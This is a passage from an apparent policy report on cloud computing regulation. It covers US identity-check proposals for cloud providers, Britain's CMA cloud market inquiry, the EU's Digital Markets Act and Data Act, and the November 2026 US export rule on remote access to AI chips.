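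Privacy groups worried about what would happen to the information. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that stores of identity data would become targets for attackers (CDT, 2024). Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information.

The AI reports also posed a legal problem, because the Stored Communications Act restricts when American providers may disclose customer records without a court order or similar legal process. The US-China Business Council thought providers could not obey both this law and the reporting requirement. It added that customers were very unlikely to give providers confidential details of their AI training to pass to the US government. A provider cannot work out most of those details for itself, so the reports would have depended on customers'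 honesty.

Foreign organisations took part mainly through their trade associations. Japan's electronics industry association and the Washington office representing German industry joined nine other groups in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The groups warned that foreign customers might think American providers were collecting their details for the police, and that this could endanger the agreement under which companies send personal data from the European Union to the United States. They asked the Department to limit the AI reports to customers from "countries of concern". That would have spared Japanese and German companies. Whether it spared Indonesian companies, including start-ups with less chance of being heard in Washington than either association, would have depended on which countries the Department listed.

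Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024), however, called identity checks "an important and appropriate first step" and advised the Department to introduce them before the rest of the proposal. It accepted that the checks would not stop all misuse.

Several critics preferred the exemption to the rule. Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) described letting providers fight abuse directly as promising, if the Department set out the minimum requirements and gave companies a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought qualifying for an exemption might take more work than the identity checks. Amazon and Microsoft already have security teams that look for abuse, so they could have qualified more easily than a small host.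 If they had obtained exemptions, most foreign customers would not have faced a check, and the smallest providers would have carried most of the burden.

### Whether customers would have left

The warning that foreign customers would move to non-American providers was raised in both 2021 and 2024. It came from Amazon, small providers and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which predicted that the rule would make American companies less competitive. Amazon and the small providers would benefit from defeating the rule, and the warning is based more on prediction than on evidence.

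Few customers would have left over price alone, since moving almost any business to another cloud costs much more than $39. Privacy and inconvenience are better reasons to choose another provider, especially for new customers, who have nothing to move. Someone opening a small account could easily choose a French or German host that asked for only an email address and a card number. A developer that needed thousands of AI chips would probably have accepted the check.

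Customers might also have avoided the rule without changing company, by signing with one of the foreign subsidiaries that the draft left out. But a subsidiary that resold capacity from an account with its parent would seem to fit the definition of a foreign reseller, and would then have needed an identification program anyway. Since hyperscalers make many of their foreign sales through subsidiaries, this ambiguity could have affected more customers than any number in the Department's tables.

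### California's narrower version

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required customer checks only for very large AI projects. It applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used above. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million, the operator would have had to identify the customer and establish whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

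SB 1047 would have covered American and foreign customers alike, and few companies anywhere rent computing on that scale. Even at $4,500 a check, identifying them would have cost very little in total, and the Jakarta company would not have been affected. But the bill would have done nothing about hackers who rent one small server at a time.

The proposed federal rule covered both hackers and AI developers. Finding hackers requires checking huge numbers of small accounts, which causes most of the cost and most of the loss of privacy. Overseeing advanced AI requires checking only a few large customers, whom providers usually know already. In the CCIA letter, associations asked the Department to split the rule in two, mainly to allow more time to rework the AI reports. A split would also have made it possible to judge whether each part was worth its cost, though this was not the associations'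 reason for requesting it.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign AI training and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued, stayed in place, so the Department could still require identity checks and use the special measures. It might also keep some of the reseller rules, because order 13984 calls for checks on foreign "sub-lessees", people who rent from another renter.

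The Department had not finished the rule by the time of the revocation. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule's status in late 2026 is less certain, but there is no clear sign that the Department has finalised it. Meanwhile, the Department has used export controls to restrict some foreign customers' access to American AI chips, and in November 2026 it extended those controls to rented chips.

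## What competition authorities found

Market researchers estimate cloud revenue from what the companies choose to disclose. A competition authority can order the same companies to hand over contracts, accounts and internal documents, and can fine them if they refuse. It can therefore learn how often customers leave, what a provider charges its rivals for software and how profitable the business is. In their published reports, however, authorities replace confidential figures with ranges such as "30–40%".

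Britain has run one of the most detailed inquiries. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, studied the market for a year and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* traces the referral to Ofcom's concerns about anti-competitive behaviour by Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA finished its investigation on July 31, 2025, and decided that competition was not working well.

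### Two leaders in Britain and Europe

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of IaaS revenue in the UK and the European Economic Area combined in 2024. Google had 5–10%. Oracle and IBM had smaller shares than Google and sold a narrower range of services, so the findings do not support counting IBM as one of four dominant providers.

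Even at the bottom of these ranges, the three leaders alone produce a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 1,825, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and at the top they produce 3,300. Platform services are less concentrated. Microsoft had 20–30% of that segment, Amazon 10–20% and Google 5–10%, which together add between 525 and 1,400 points to the index.

Gartner's and Synergy's figures differ in the same way, and the CMA gives a reason to put more weight on the narrower market. Many independent software companies sell platform services but run them on infrastructure they rent, often from the same large providers. The CMA concluded that these software companies put little competitive pressure on the companies that own the data centres.

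The CMA also looked at providers' capacity and where new customers and revenue were going. It concluded that Amazon and Microsoft would probably keep their lead. A newcomer that fails can't recover most of what it spent on data centres and equipment, and larger providers have lower average costs. Splitting the market among many small providers could therefore make cloud computing more expensive to supply, even if each provider took a smaller profit.

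### How rarely customers switch

Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Using several providers at once (multi-cloud) is more common, especially among large customers, but even they tend to spend most of their money with one provider.

Low switching rates can mean that customers are satisfied or that they find it hard to leave. Customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they were getting, but many also thought that moving, or adding a second provider, wouldn't be worth it. The CMA found both commercial and technical reasons for this.

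The main commercial reason is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. Suppose that storing a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month and moving it out costs 9 cents. A company with an archive of 500,000 gigabytes pays $10,000 a month for storage and would pay $45,000 to leave, the equivalent of four and a half months' storage. The Jakarta company, which mostly pays for processing, might move out 2,000 gigabytes of results for $180, about 0.1% of its $193,500 order. These prices are invented, but the CMA also found that egress fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending.

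The technical barriers come from differences between the clouds. A hospital that has built its records system around one provider's database may have to rewrite the system to use another's. Its staff may know only one provider's tools, and an application split between two clouds can run slowly because the data has to travel between them. The CMA also found that providers don't explain well enough how customers can get around these problems.

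These barriers would matter much less to the Jakarta company, which brings its own software and leaves after six weeks.

The CMA did not accept every complaint about the large providers. Many customers sign agreements to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, but the CMA found that rivals could profitably compete for these customers. It also found that cloud credits, which let customers such as start-ups use services free at first, were not currently harming competition, but could if they became larger.

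### Microsoft's software licences

Microsoft sells cloud computing and also software that many businesses run in the cloud, including Windows Server, the database program SQL Server and its office applications. Amazon and Google need licences to offer this software to their cloud customers. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged them more for a product than it charged its own cloud customers.

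Suppose Microsoft charges a customer $40 a month for a database licence on its own cloud, Azure, but charges Amazon $50. If Amazon passes on the full price, it must charge $10 a month less than Microsoft for computing to match the total price. Amazon can still compete, but at a disadvantage, which lawyers call partial foreclosure. The CMA compared Amazon's and Google's profit margins on services that included Microsoft software and found them consistent with such a disadvantage.

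Besides the restrictions on price, Microsoft does not license some products to Amazon and Google at all, and customers who already own a licence usually can't use it on those companies' clouds. Some of the software was much more common on Azure than on the other two clouds, and the CMA thought the difference was too large to come entirely from customers' preferences.

When the CMA published provisional findings in January 2025, Microsoft complained that the regulator was fixating on old products instead of preparing Britain for AI. But the CMA found that many businesses could not or would not give up these products, which can keep them as customers for a long time.

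Amazon and Google passed on to their customers at least some of the cost of licensing Microsoft's software, even though Microsoft's own cloud did not face the same cost. By contrast, the American refineries that Muehlegger and Sweeney studied passed on almost nothing when a cost affected only one of them. A regulation that bound only some cloud providers might therefore raise their prices more than the refinery study suggests, though the CMA does not say how much of the software cost reached customers.

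### Profits and the cost to customers

The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" from their cloud services for several years. The cost of capital is the return investors require to put money into a business. In a competitive market, new rivals would usually reduce high profits over time, even if those profits might have begun as the reward for a good invention or a risky investment. The CMA saw the fact that these returns had lasted as evidence of market power.

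The evidence on prices was less clear, since some had risen and others had fallen. The CMA did not calculate how much customers were overpaying. As an illustration, it said that if prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market, UK customers, who spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, would be paying about £500 million a year too much.

News reports can easily present that illustration as a finding. A 1% overcharge would cost customers about £104 million a year and a 10% overcharge about £955 million, but the inquiry doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth. Relative to revenue, even a 1% overcharge would be several times the US Commerce Department's high estimate of the cost of identity checks. Weak competition may therefore affect foreign customers' bills more than the compliance costs that providers complain about.

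Microsoft and Amazon both rejected the CMA's conclusions, City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reported. Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic and competitive, and objected that the recommendations left out Google. Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted and said it could make Britain an outlier and less predictable for businesses.

The companies have invested heavily, as they say. The CMA accepted that new data centres can benefit customers, but added that spending on this scale might also discourage smaller firms from entering the market.

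### Why Britain chose voluntary changes

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA's Board prioritise investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services under a newer law. This status would allow the CMA to write rules of conduct for each company and change them as the market develops. The group called this approach the only effective remedy that would cover all the problems it had found.

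In March 2026, the Board decided instead to keep working with both companies on voluntary changes, without opening an SMS investigation into either company's cloud services. The CMA announced this in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Doug Gurr, who chairs the Board and once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

Amazon and Microsoft agreed to stop charging UK customers for moving their data out when they switch. The waiver lasts at least 180 days and applies as soon as a customer decides to move even one service. Both companies would also reduce data charges for customers using several clouds, and introduce products that connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Customers and competitors would get a clear way to ask for technical information and features that help different clouds work together.

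These promises deal directly with egress fees but only partly with the technical barriers. The CMA said that their effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and that managing applications across several clouds needed to become easier. The Board planned to review progress after six months and kept the option of returning to formal powers, but customers gained no new legal right to enforce the commitments. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes the decision as bringing some closure to issues Ofcom first investigated in 2022.

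The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it decided to open an SMS investigation in May 2026 into Microsoft's business software, including its operating systems, databases and office applications. The investigation could let the CMA change the licence terms without designating Azure. The law allows nine months for such an investigation, so one that opened in May would normally finish in early 2027.

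### Why the EU designated Amazon and Microsoft

The European Union chose binding rules. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses "gatekeeper" more narrowly than Kraakman did, to mean a company that the European Commission has designated for a named service and that has extra duties in running it. On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated Amazon for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft for Azure, the first cloud services to come under the law.

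Cloud computing had been on the DMA's list of services from the start, but no provider had met the usual tests. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that a company normally qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if the service has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company has to meet the tests for three years. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, but the user test is a problem because cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, and the individuals behind each contract are hard to count.

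The Commission can also designate a service that misses these thresholds, after a market investigation. On November 18, 2025, it opened one investigation into Amazon and another into Microsoft (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). By June 25, 2026, it had reached the preliminary view that both companies' cloud services qualified. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) cites the services' turnover, capacity and investment, their established customers and the high cost of switching.

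The final decisions rest on much the same reasons. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two companies are the largest providers in the EU, and many businesses depend on them to offer digital services to consumers. The technical features of the cloud services make it difficult for those businesses to leave. The Commission also says that both companies have held a leading position for nearly two decades, but this overstates Microsoft's record, since Azure only went on general sale in 2010.

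Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). It says the Commission was wrong on both the facts and the law, and that the decision could discourage investment, slow access to AI and raise costs for European organisations (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). The warning about costs is plausible if providers recover lost egress fees through other prices, but Amazon has an obvious interest in making it.

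The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) argues that cloud providers are not gateways because businesses do not rely on them to reach European consumers. An app store brings buyers and sellers together, whereas travellers don't choose a hotel's website because it runs on Azure. The Chamber has a point about how the services differ, but the DMA lists cloud computing by name, and a hotel whose cloud provider fails can't take online bookings, so the Commission's broader idea of a gateway isn't unreasonable.

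The Chamber would prefer the Commission to use Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission would then have to prove harmful conduct by a particular company. The DMA lets the Commission set conditions before proving an abuse, which is quicker but more likely to restrict harmless behaviour.

### Why Google escaped designation

The Commission opened no designation investigation into Google in November 2025 and did not explain why in its announcement. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud and of Google's Gemini AI models. The Commission most likely left Google out because its European cloud business was much smaller when the investigations began. Two of the Commission's main arguments, size and a long-held lead, apply more to Amazon and Microsoft.

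The CMA's market share figures support this distinction, since Amazon and Microsoft each had at least three times Google's share of IaaS in 2024. Microsoft's complaint is stronger when applied to the future. Synergy's figures show Google with 16% of the worldwide market by the third quarter of 2026, only three percentage points behind Microsoft. If Google kept growing at its rivals' expense, rules that bound only those rivals would become harder to justify.

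### What Amazon and Microsoft have to change

Both companies have until June 2027 to comply. Under the DMA, they can't restrict users from switching between software services that run on their clouds, which might make it harder to tie software to a particular cloud. They must also let end users move their data continuously and in real time. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other provisions were designed with cloud computing in mind.

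Even the DMA's data provision is awkward to apply to cloud services, because it gives end users and business users different rights to data, and one company may be both. Business users are those that use a service to supply their own customers. An online shop that hosts its website on AWS is a business user, but a company that only does its accounting there looks more like an end user.

Two other duties are easier to apply. According to a Commission official whom Faisal cites, the companies can't use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with the businesses that run those services. Google's cloud isn't covered, so this duty doesn't help limit the conflict of interest that arises when, for instance, Google rents chips to Anthropic. The companies also can't impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on customers who want to end their contracts.

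A company that breaks the DMA's rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches (Stan, 2026, *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*). Ten per cent of Amazon's $638 billion turnover in 2024 would be about $64 billion, roughly the worldwide revenue of its IaaS business that year. In practice, the Commission has fined companies far less. Its first DMA fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

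The Commission also opened a third investigation in November 2025, to assess whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing. It covers obstacles to making different clouds work together, limits on business users' access to data, the bundling of services, and unbalanced contracts. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) confirms that the investigation was still open when the Commission announced the designations. The Commission aimed to finish within about 18 months, or around May 2027. It could then update the obligations, and Faisal reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has already said cloud providers may face interoperability requirements.

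### Switching rights under the Data Act

The DMA's duties apply to only two cloud providers, but another EU law, the Data Act, gives customers switching rights against almost all of them. It has applied since September 12, 2025, and covers providers of any size that serve customers in the EU, wherever they are based. A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts switching. It then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

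Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge departing customers only what the switch costs the provider. From January 12, 2027, they can't charge for switching at all. The ban covers egress fees for a customer that is leaving, but doesn't cancel the penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. A customer that stays and uses two clouds together may still have to pay the provider's cost of transferring data between them.

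The law also addresses technical barriers by requiring IaaS providers to take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results from the same type of service elsewhere. Providers of platform services and finished software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common, machine-readable format. Neither duty requires a provider to rebuild a customer's application for a competitor's cloud, so a hospital with a specialised records system could still face a large bill for engineers.

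The table compares the changes in Britain with the two EU laws.

| | UK commitments | Data Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Amazon and Microsoft | Almost all that sell in the EU | Amazon and Microsoft |
| Customers protected | UK | EU | EU |
| Cost of leaving | No egress fee for at least 180 days | No switching charge from January 2027 | No disproportionate exit conditions |
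| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes, with compliance due by June 2027 |

The Jakarta company is in none of the protected groups but may still benefit. In March 2024, two months after the Data Act entered into force, Amazon stopped charging customers worldwide for moving their data out when they left. It said this followed the direction of the Act. European regulation thus reduced a cost for customers in countries that had no say in it, the reverse of the problem with American compliance costs.

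Companies don't always extend such changes to customers in every country. Amazon's and Microsoft's 2026 commitments on using several clouds are for UK customers. A worldwide policy is simpler to run, but a local one lets the provider keep charging customers elsewhere. Whether customers in small countries benefit probably depends on which option the provider finds more profitable.

### What the inquiries found about AI chips

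The CMA drew its evidence on lock-in mainly from ordinary cloud computing. It treated AI chips separately and found they had little effect on competition in the wider infrastructure market. A retailer can't sensibly replace the ordinary servers behind its website with AI chips, so a neocloud that rents out thousands of chips doesn't force Amazon to lower its server prices. Those chips had few customers, most of them AI developers.

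Amazon, Microsoft and Google were nevertheless all strong suppliers of AI chips and related services, and the CMA considered other cloud companies significantly weaker. Its published summary does not give anyone's share of the AI chip rental market, so it can't be used to check Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips. The CMA's switching rate of under 1% should not be applied to AI developers.

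Authorities have reached different views about how much AI affects the choice of cloud provider. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited part in customers' choices, though it expected this to change. Less than a year later, the European Commission called Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Demand may have changed quickly, or the Commission may have given more weight to early signs. The Commission made no finding about control of AI chips.

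In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the agreements required the two developers to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff also found that the partners could get technical and business information that other companies couldn't. A ban on egress fees would do little about this kind of dependence, because it comes from investment contracts. The dependence has since weakened, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both added suppliers.

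AI could also make ordinary switching easier. The CMA noted in March 2026 that coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, should reduce the engineering work "at least to a degree". If an agent can rewrite most of an application for another cloud in days, the technical barriers the CMA described in 2025 will matter less. The customer would still have to test the new version and train its staff, and any restrictions in its Microsoft licences would still apply.

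### Whether easier switching reduces exposure to foreign rules

Easier switching helps a customer escape another country's rules only if it can move to a provider that those rules don't reach. Moving from Amazon to Google wouldn't free it from US rules. The direct connections that Amazon and Microsoft promised the CMA would help a customer keep working if one company had an outage, but not if Washington ordered Amazon, Microsoft and Google to stop serving it.

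Customers currently switch providers too rarely to change market shares much. Synergy estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European market in 2025. If 1% of their customers, with average spending, left for European providers each year, the three would lose only 0.7 percentage points of the market annually. If those customers instead chose new providers in proportion to current market shares, most would move to another American company, and European providers would gain only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year.

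European providers could gain more from new spending than from customers switching. The CMA found that UK cloud spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. In a European market growing at that rate, about 23% of next year's spending would be new. If European providers, which have about 15% of the market, won 30% of the new spending and kept their existing business, their share would rise by about 3.5 points in a year, five times as much as in the switching example. But much new spending comes from existing customers who expand on the cloud they already use. Lower data charges and compatible systems might help more by making it easier for those customers to start new projects with another provider than by leading them to move existing ones.

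The benefit of moving to a European provider also depends on which rule the customer wants to avoid. The move could spare a company an American identity check, but not the export controls on American chips.

Legal switching rights are least useful in an emergency. Switching on the Data Act's timetable depends on the old provider cooperating for weeks or months, but a government order to cut a customer off could take effect immediately. A company worried about such an order would need to keep a recent copy of its data, and preferably a working version of its most important systems, with a provider outside that government's reach. Cheaper data transfers and common technical standards would make this less expensive, but the company would still have to pay for two systems. These preparations would also make it harder for governments to oversee AI through cloud providers.

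## How US rules on remote access to AI chips work

US export controls cover American chips even when they are in a French or Malaysian data centre. Until recently, the controls hardly affected cloud customers because they applied to buying chips, not renting them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a US licence to buy a single advanced AI chip but could rent thousands without a licence. The US Commerce Department closed most of this gap in November 2026.

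### Why renting was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology (meaning technical information, such as a chip design) that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A customer that rents a machine over a network receives none of these, because the chip stays in the data center and the customer gets back only the results of its own calculations.

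Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a law firm's note from November 2026, traces the official position to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. Similarly, it did not count a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided that the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

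Separate rules forbid Americans to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, and renting computers to such a programme can count as support. But a provider did not need a licence just because its customer was a company it could not have shipped the chips to.

The opinions became more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. An AI developer needs the calculations and has little reason to care who owns the chip. In November 2023 the Bureau began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the receiving office was in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, but the rule did not stop them from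 renting chips that someone else owned.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried the broader approach of limiting how many advanced chips most countries could import. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes the rule as a licensing system with three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies were in the top tier, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom one. Most countries were in the middle tier, each with a general allowance equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

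Large cloud companies could get better terms by becoming "validated end users". There were two kinds of approval, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes to clients. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies from other countries, except those in the bottom tier, could apply for national status, which covered particular countries.

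Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its chips. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. A company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

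Those 70,000 chips would not have counted towards Malaysia's general allowance of 50,000, so one hyperscaler could have installed more chips there than the allowance permitted. A Malaysian company could also have exceeded the allowance by obtaining national status, which had a limit of roughly 320,000 chips over two years. But it would first have had to meet the same security standards as Amazon or Microsoft, which already had the staff and certificates to do so.

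Microsoft objected to the rule despite the advantage it gave hyperscalers. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle tier might turn to Chinese suppliers because they could not count on getting enough American chips. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officers not to enforce it and said it would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed on the books for another 18 months, which caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau (2026) had to issue guidance confirming that it still required licences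 for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. It also told legitimate data centre operators that they did not have to stop existing use of their chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It has no national allowances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a new licence requirement that depends on who will use the chips. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

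A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a reseller in Singapore.

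Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot protect itself by deliberately not asking. Suppose a server maker ships 5,000 chips to a new data centre in Malaysia whose only announced customer is a Chinese AI company. The server maker would have trouble arguing that it did not know who would use them.

A data centre's customers can also change after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian company buys chips to serve Japanese customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence first, because the Bureau treats the new use as an "in-country transfer" even though the chips stay where they are. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. This lets the Bureau regulate rentals without classifying a rental itself as an export, which is why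 Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of Chinese companies that want to own chips in third countries. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January for sales of some chips to China, but kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese company in Malaysia may now find it easier to get permission to rent a large number of chips than to buy them.

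### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export controls. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

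12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

A data centre can therefore supply up to 757 H100s to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold. Calculating with 16-bit operations gives the same answer, because the H100 performs half as many of them per second as 8-bit operations. TPP excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

The threshold stays the same as chips improve, so a customer using newer chips reaches it with fewer of them.

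| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

The TPP figures come from the manufacturers' published speeds. They are consistent with the January 2026 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP.

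The threshold is low compared with the largest AI projects. At $3.00 per chip per hour, the price in the earlier example, 758 chips would cost about $20 million a year. Oracle's campus in Abilene has more than 600 times as much capacity. Running at full speed, 758 H100s would take over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's AI order would have required a report. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train one of the most advanced models. The Bureau wants to cover running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can run a finished model for many users.

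TPP measures capacity at a given moment, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A customer that rents 758 chips for one week exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, although the second customer gets about 144 times as much computing.

It is less clear whose chips a data centre has to add together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to "companies", which could mean adding up every customer from the listed countries. Suppose 12 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 64 H100s, as the Jakarta company does. Each uses about 1 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they use 768 chips and about 12.2 million TPP. The data centre would need a licence to serve them only if it had to count their chips together.

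The provider may also have to add up chips at different sites. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. This prevents a provider from putting 400 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings and counting them separately. The rule could affect hyperscalers more than small providers, because hyperscalers routinely link their data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that providers consider keeping the machines that serve customers from the listed countries separate from their other machines.

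### Checking customers and the exception for recommender systems

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. According to the rule's summary, this includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the listed countries. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered only people who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it.

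A provider collects more information than it needs to decide whether a licence is necessary. For example, a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore would not trigger the licence requirement even if a Chinese investor held a 10% stake in it, but the provider would still have to look into that investor.

This probably means the Jakarta company will have to answer questions about its owners. Its 64 H100s are only 8% of the threshold, so a provider that counts each customer separately could reasonably ask very little. But a provider that adds customers together would need to know which of its small customers have Chinese parent companies, and would have a reason to ask all of them. Because the counting rule is unclear, the number of ordinary customers who face checks could depend on how providers interpret it.

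The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show, because the Bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could cover a lot of computing, since Meta may use about half of its AI chips for recommendations. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, rents chips from Oracle and has an obvious use for the exception.

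However, ByteDance also develops large AI models, and the same chips can both run recommendations and train those models. A company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model at night. The exception's reliability therefore depends on whether the provider can detect such a change or the customer is honest about it.

### Deadlines

Some data centres were already supplying more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries when the rule came out. They must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027), or "face future export restrictions". The government's procedures normally allow up to 90 days to decide an application, not counting some of the time it spends waiting for information, so a provider that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline.

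The 90-day period seems less generous than the May 2026 guidance, under which legitimate operators could continue existing use. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". If the Bureau believes some data centres were already breaking the law by serving Chinese customers, a provider that applies for a licence may draw attention to a past violation. That might discourage the providers with the most Chinese business from applying.

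Shipments already on their way had up to 30 days to arrive under the old rules, subject to conditions. Companies and governments can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, but must comply in the meantime. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual American requirement to publish a proposal first. The Department also did not have to analyse the cost to small businesses, although it did for the 2024 customer checks. This exemption lets the Department act quickly, but foreign customers and small providers have less chance to point out mistakes before a rule affects them.

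### Why the rule reaches non-American clouds

The rule applies to chips, so it makes little difference whether the data centre belongs to Amazon, one of its foreign subsidiaries or a Malaysian family business.

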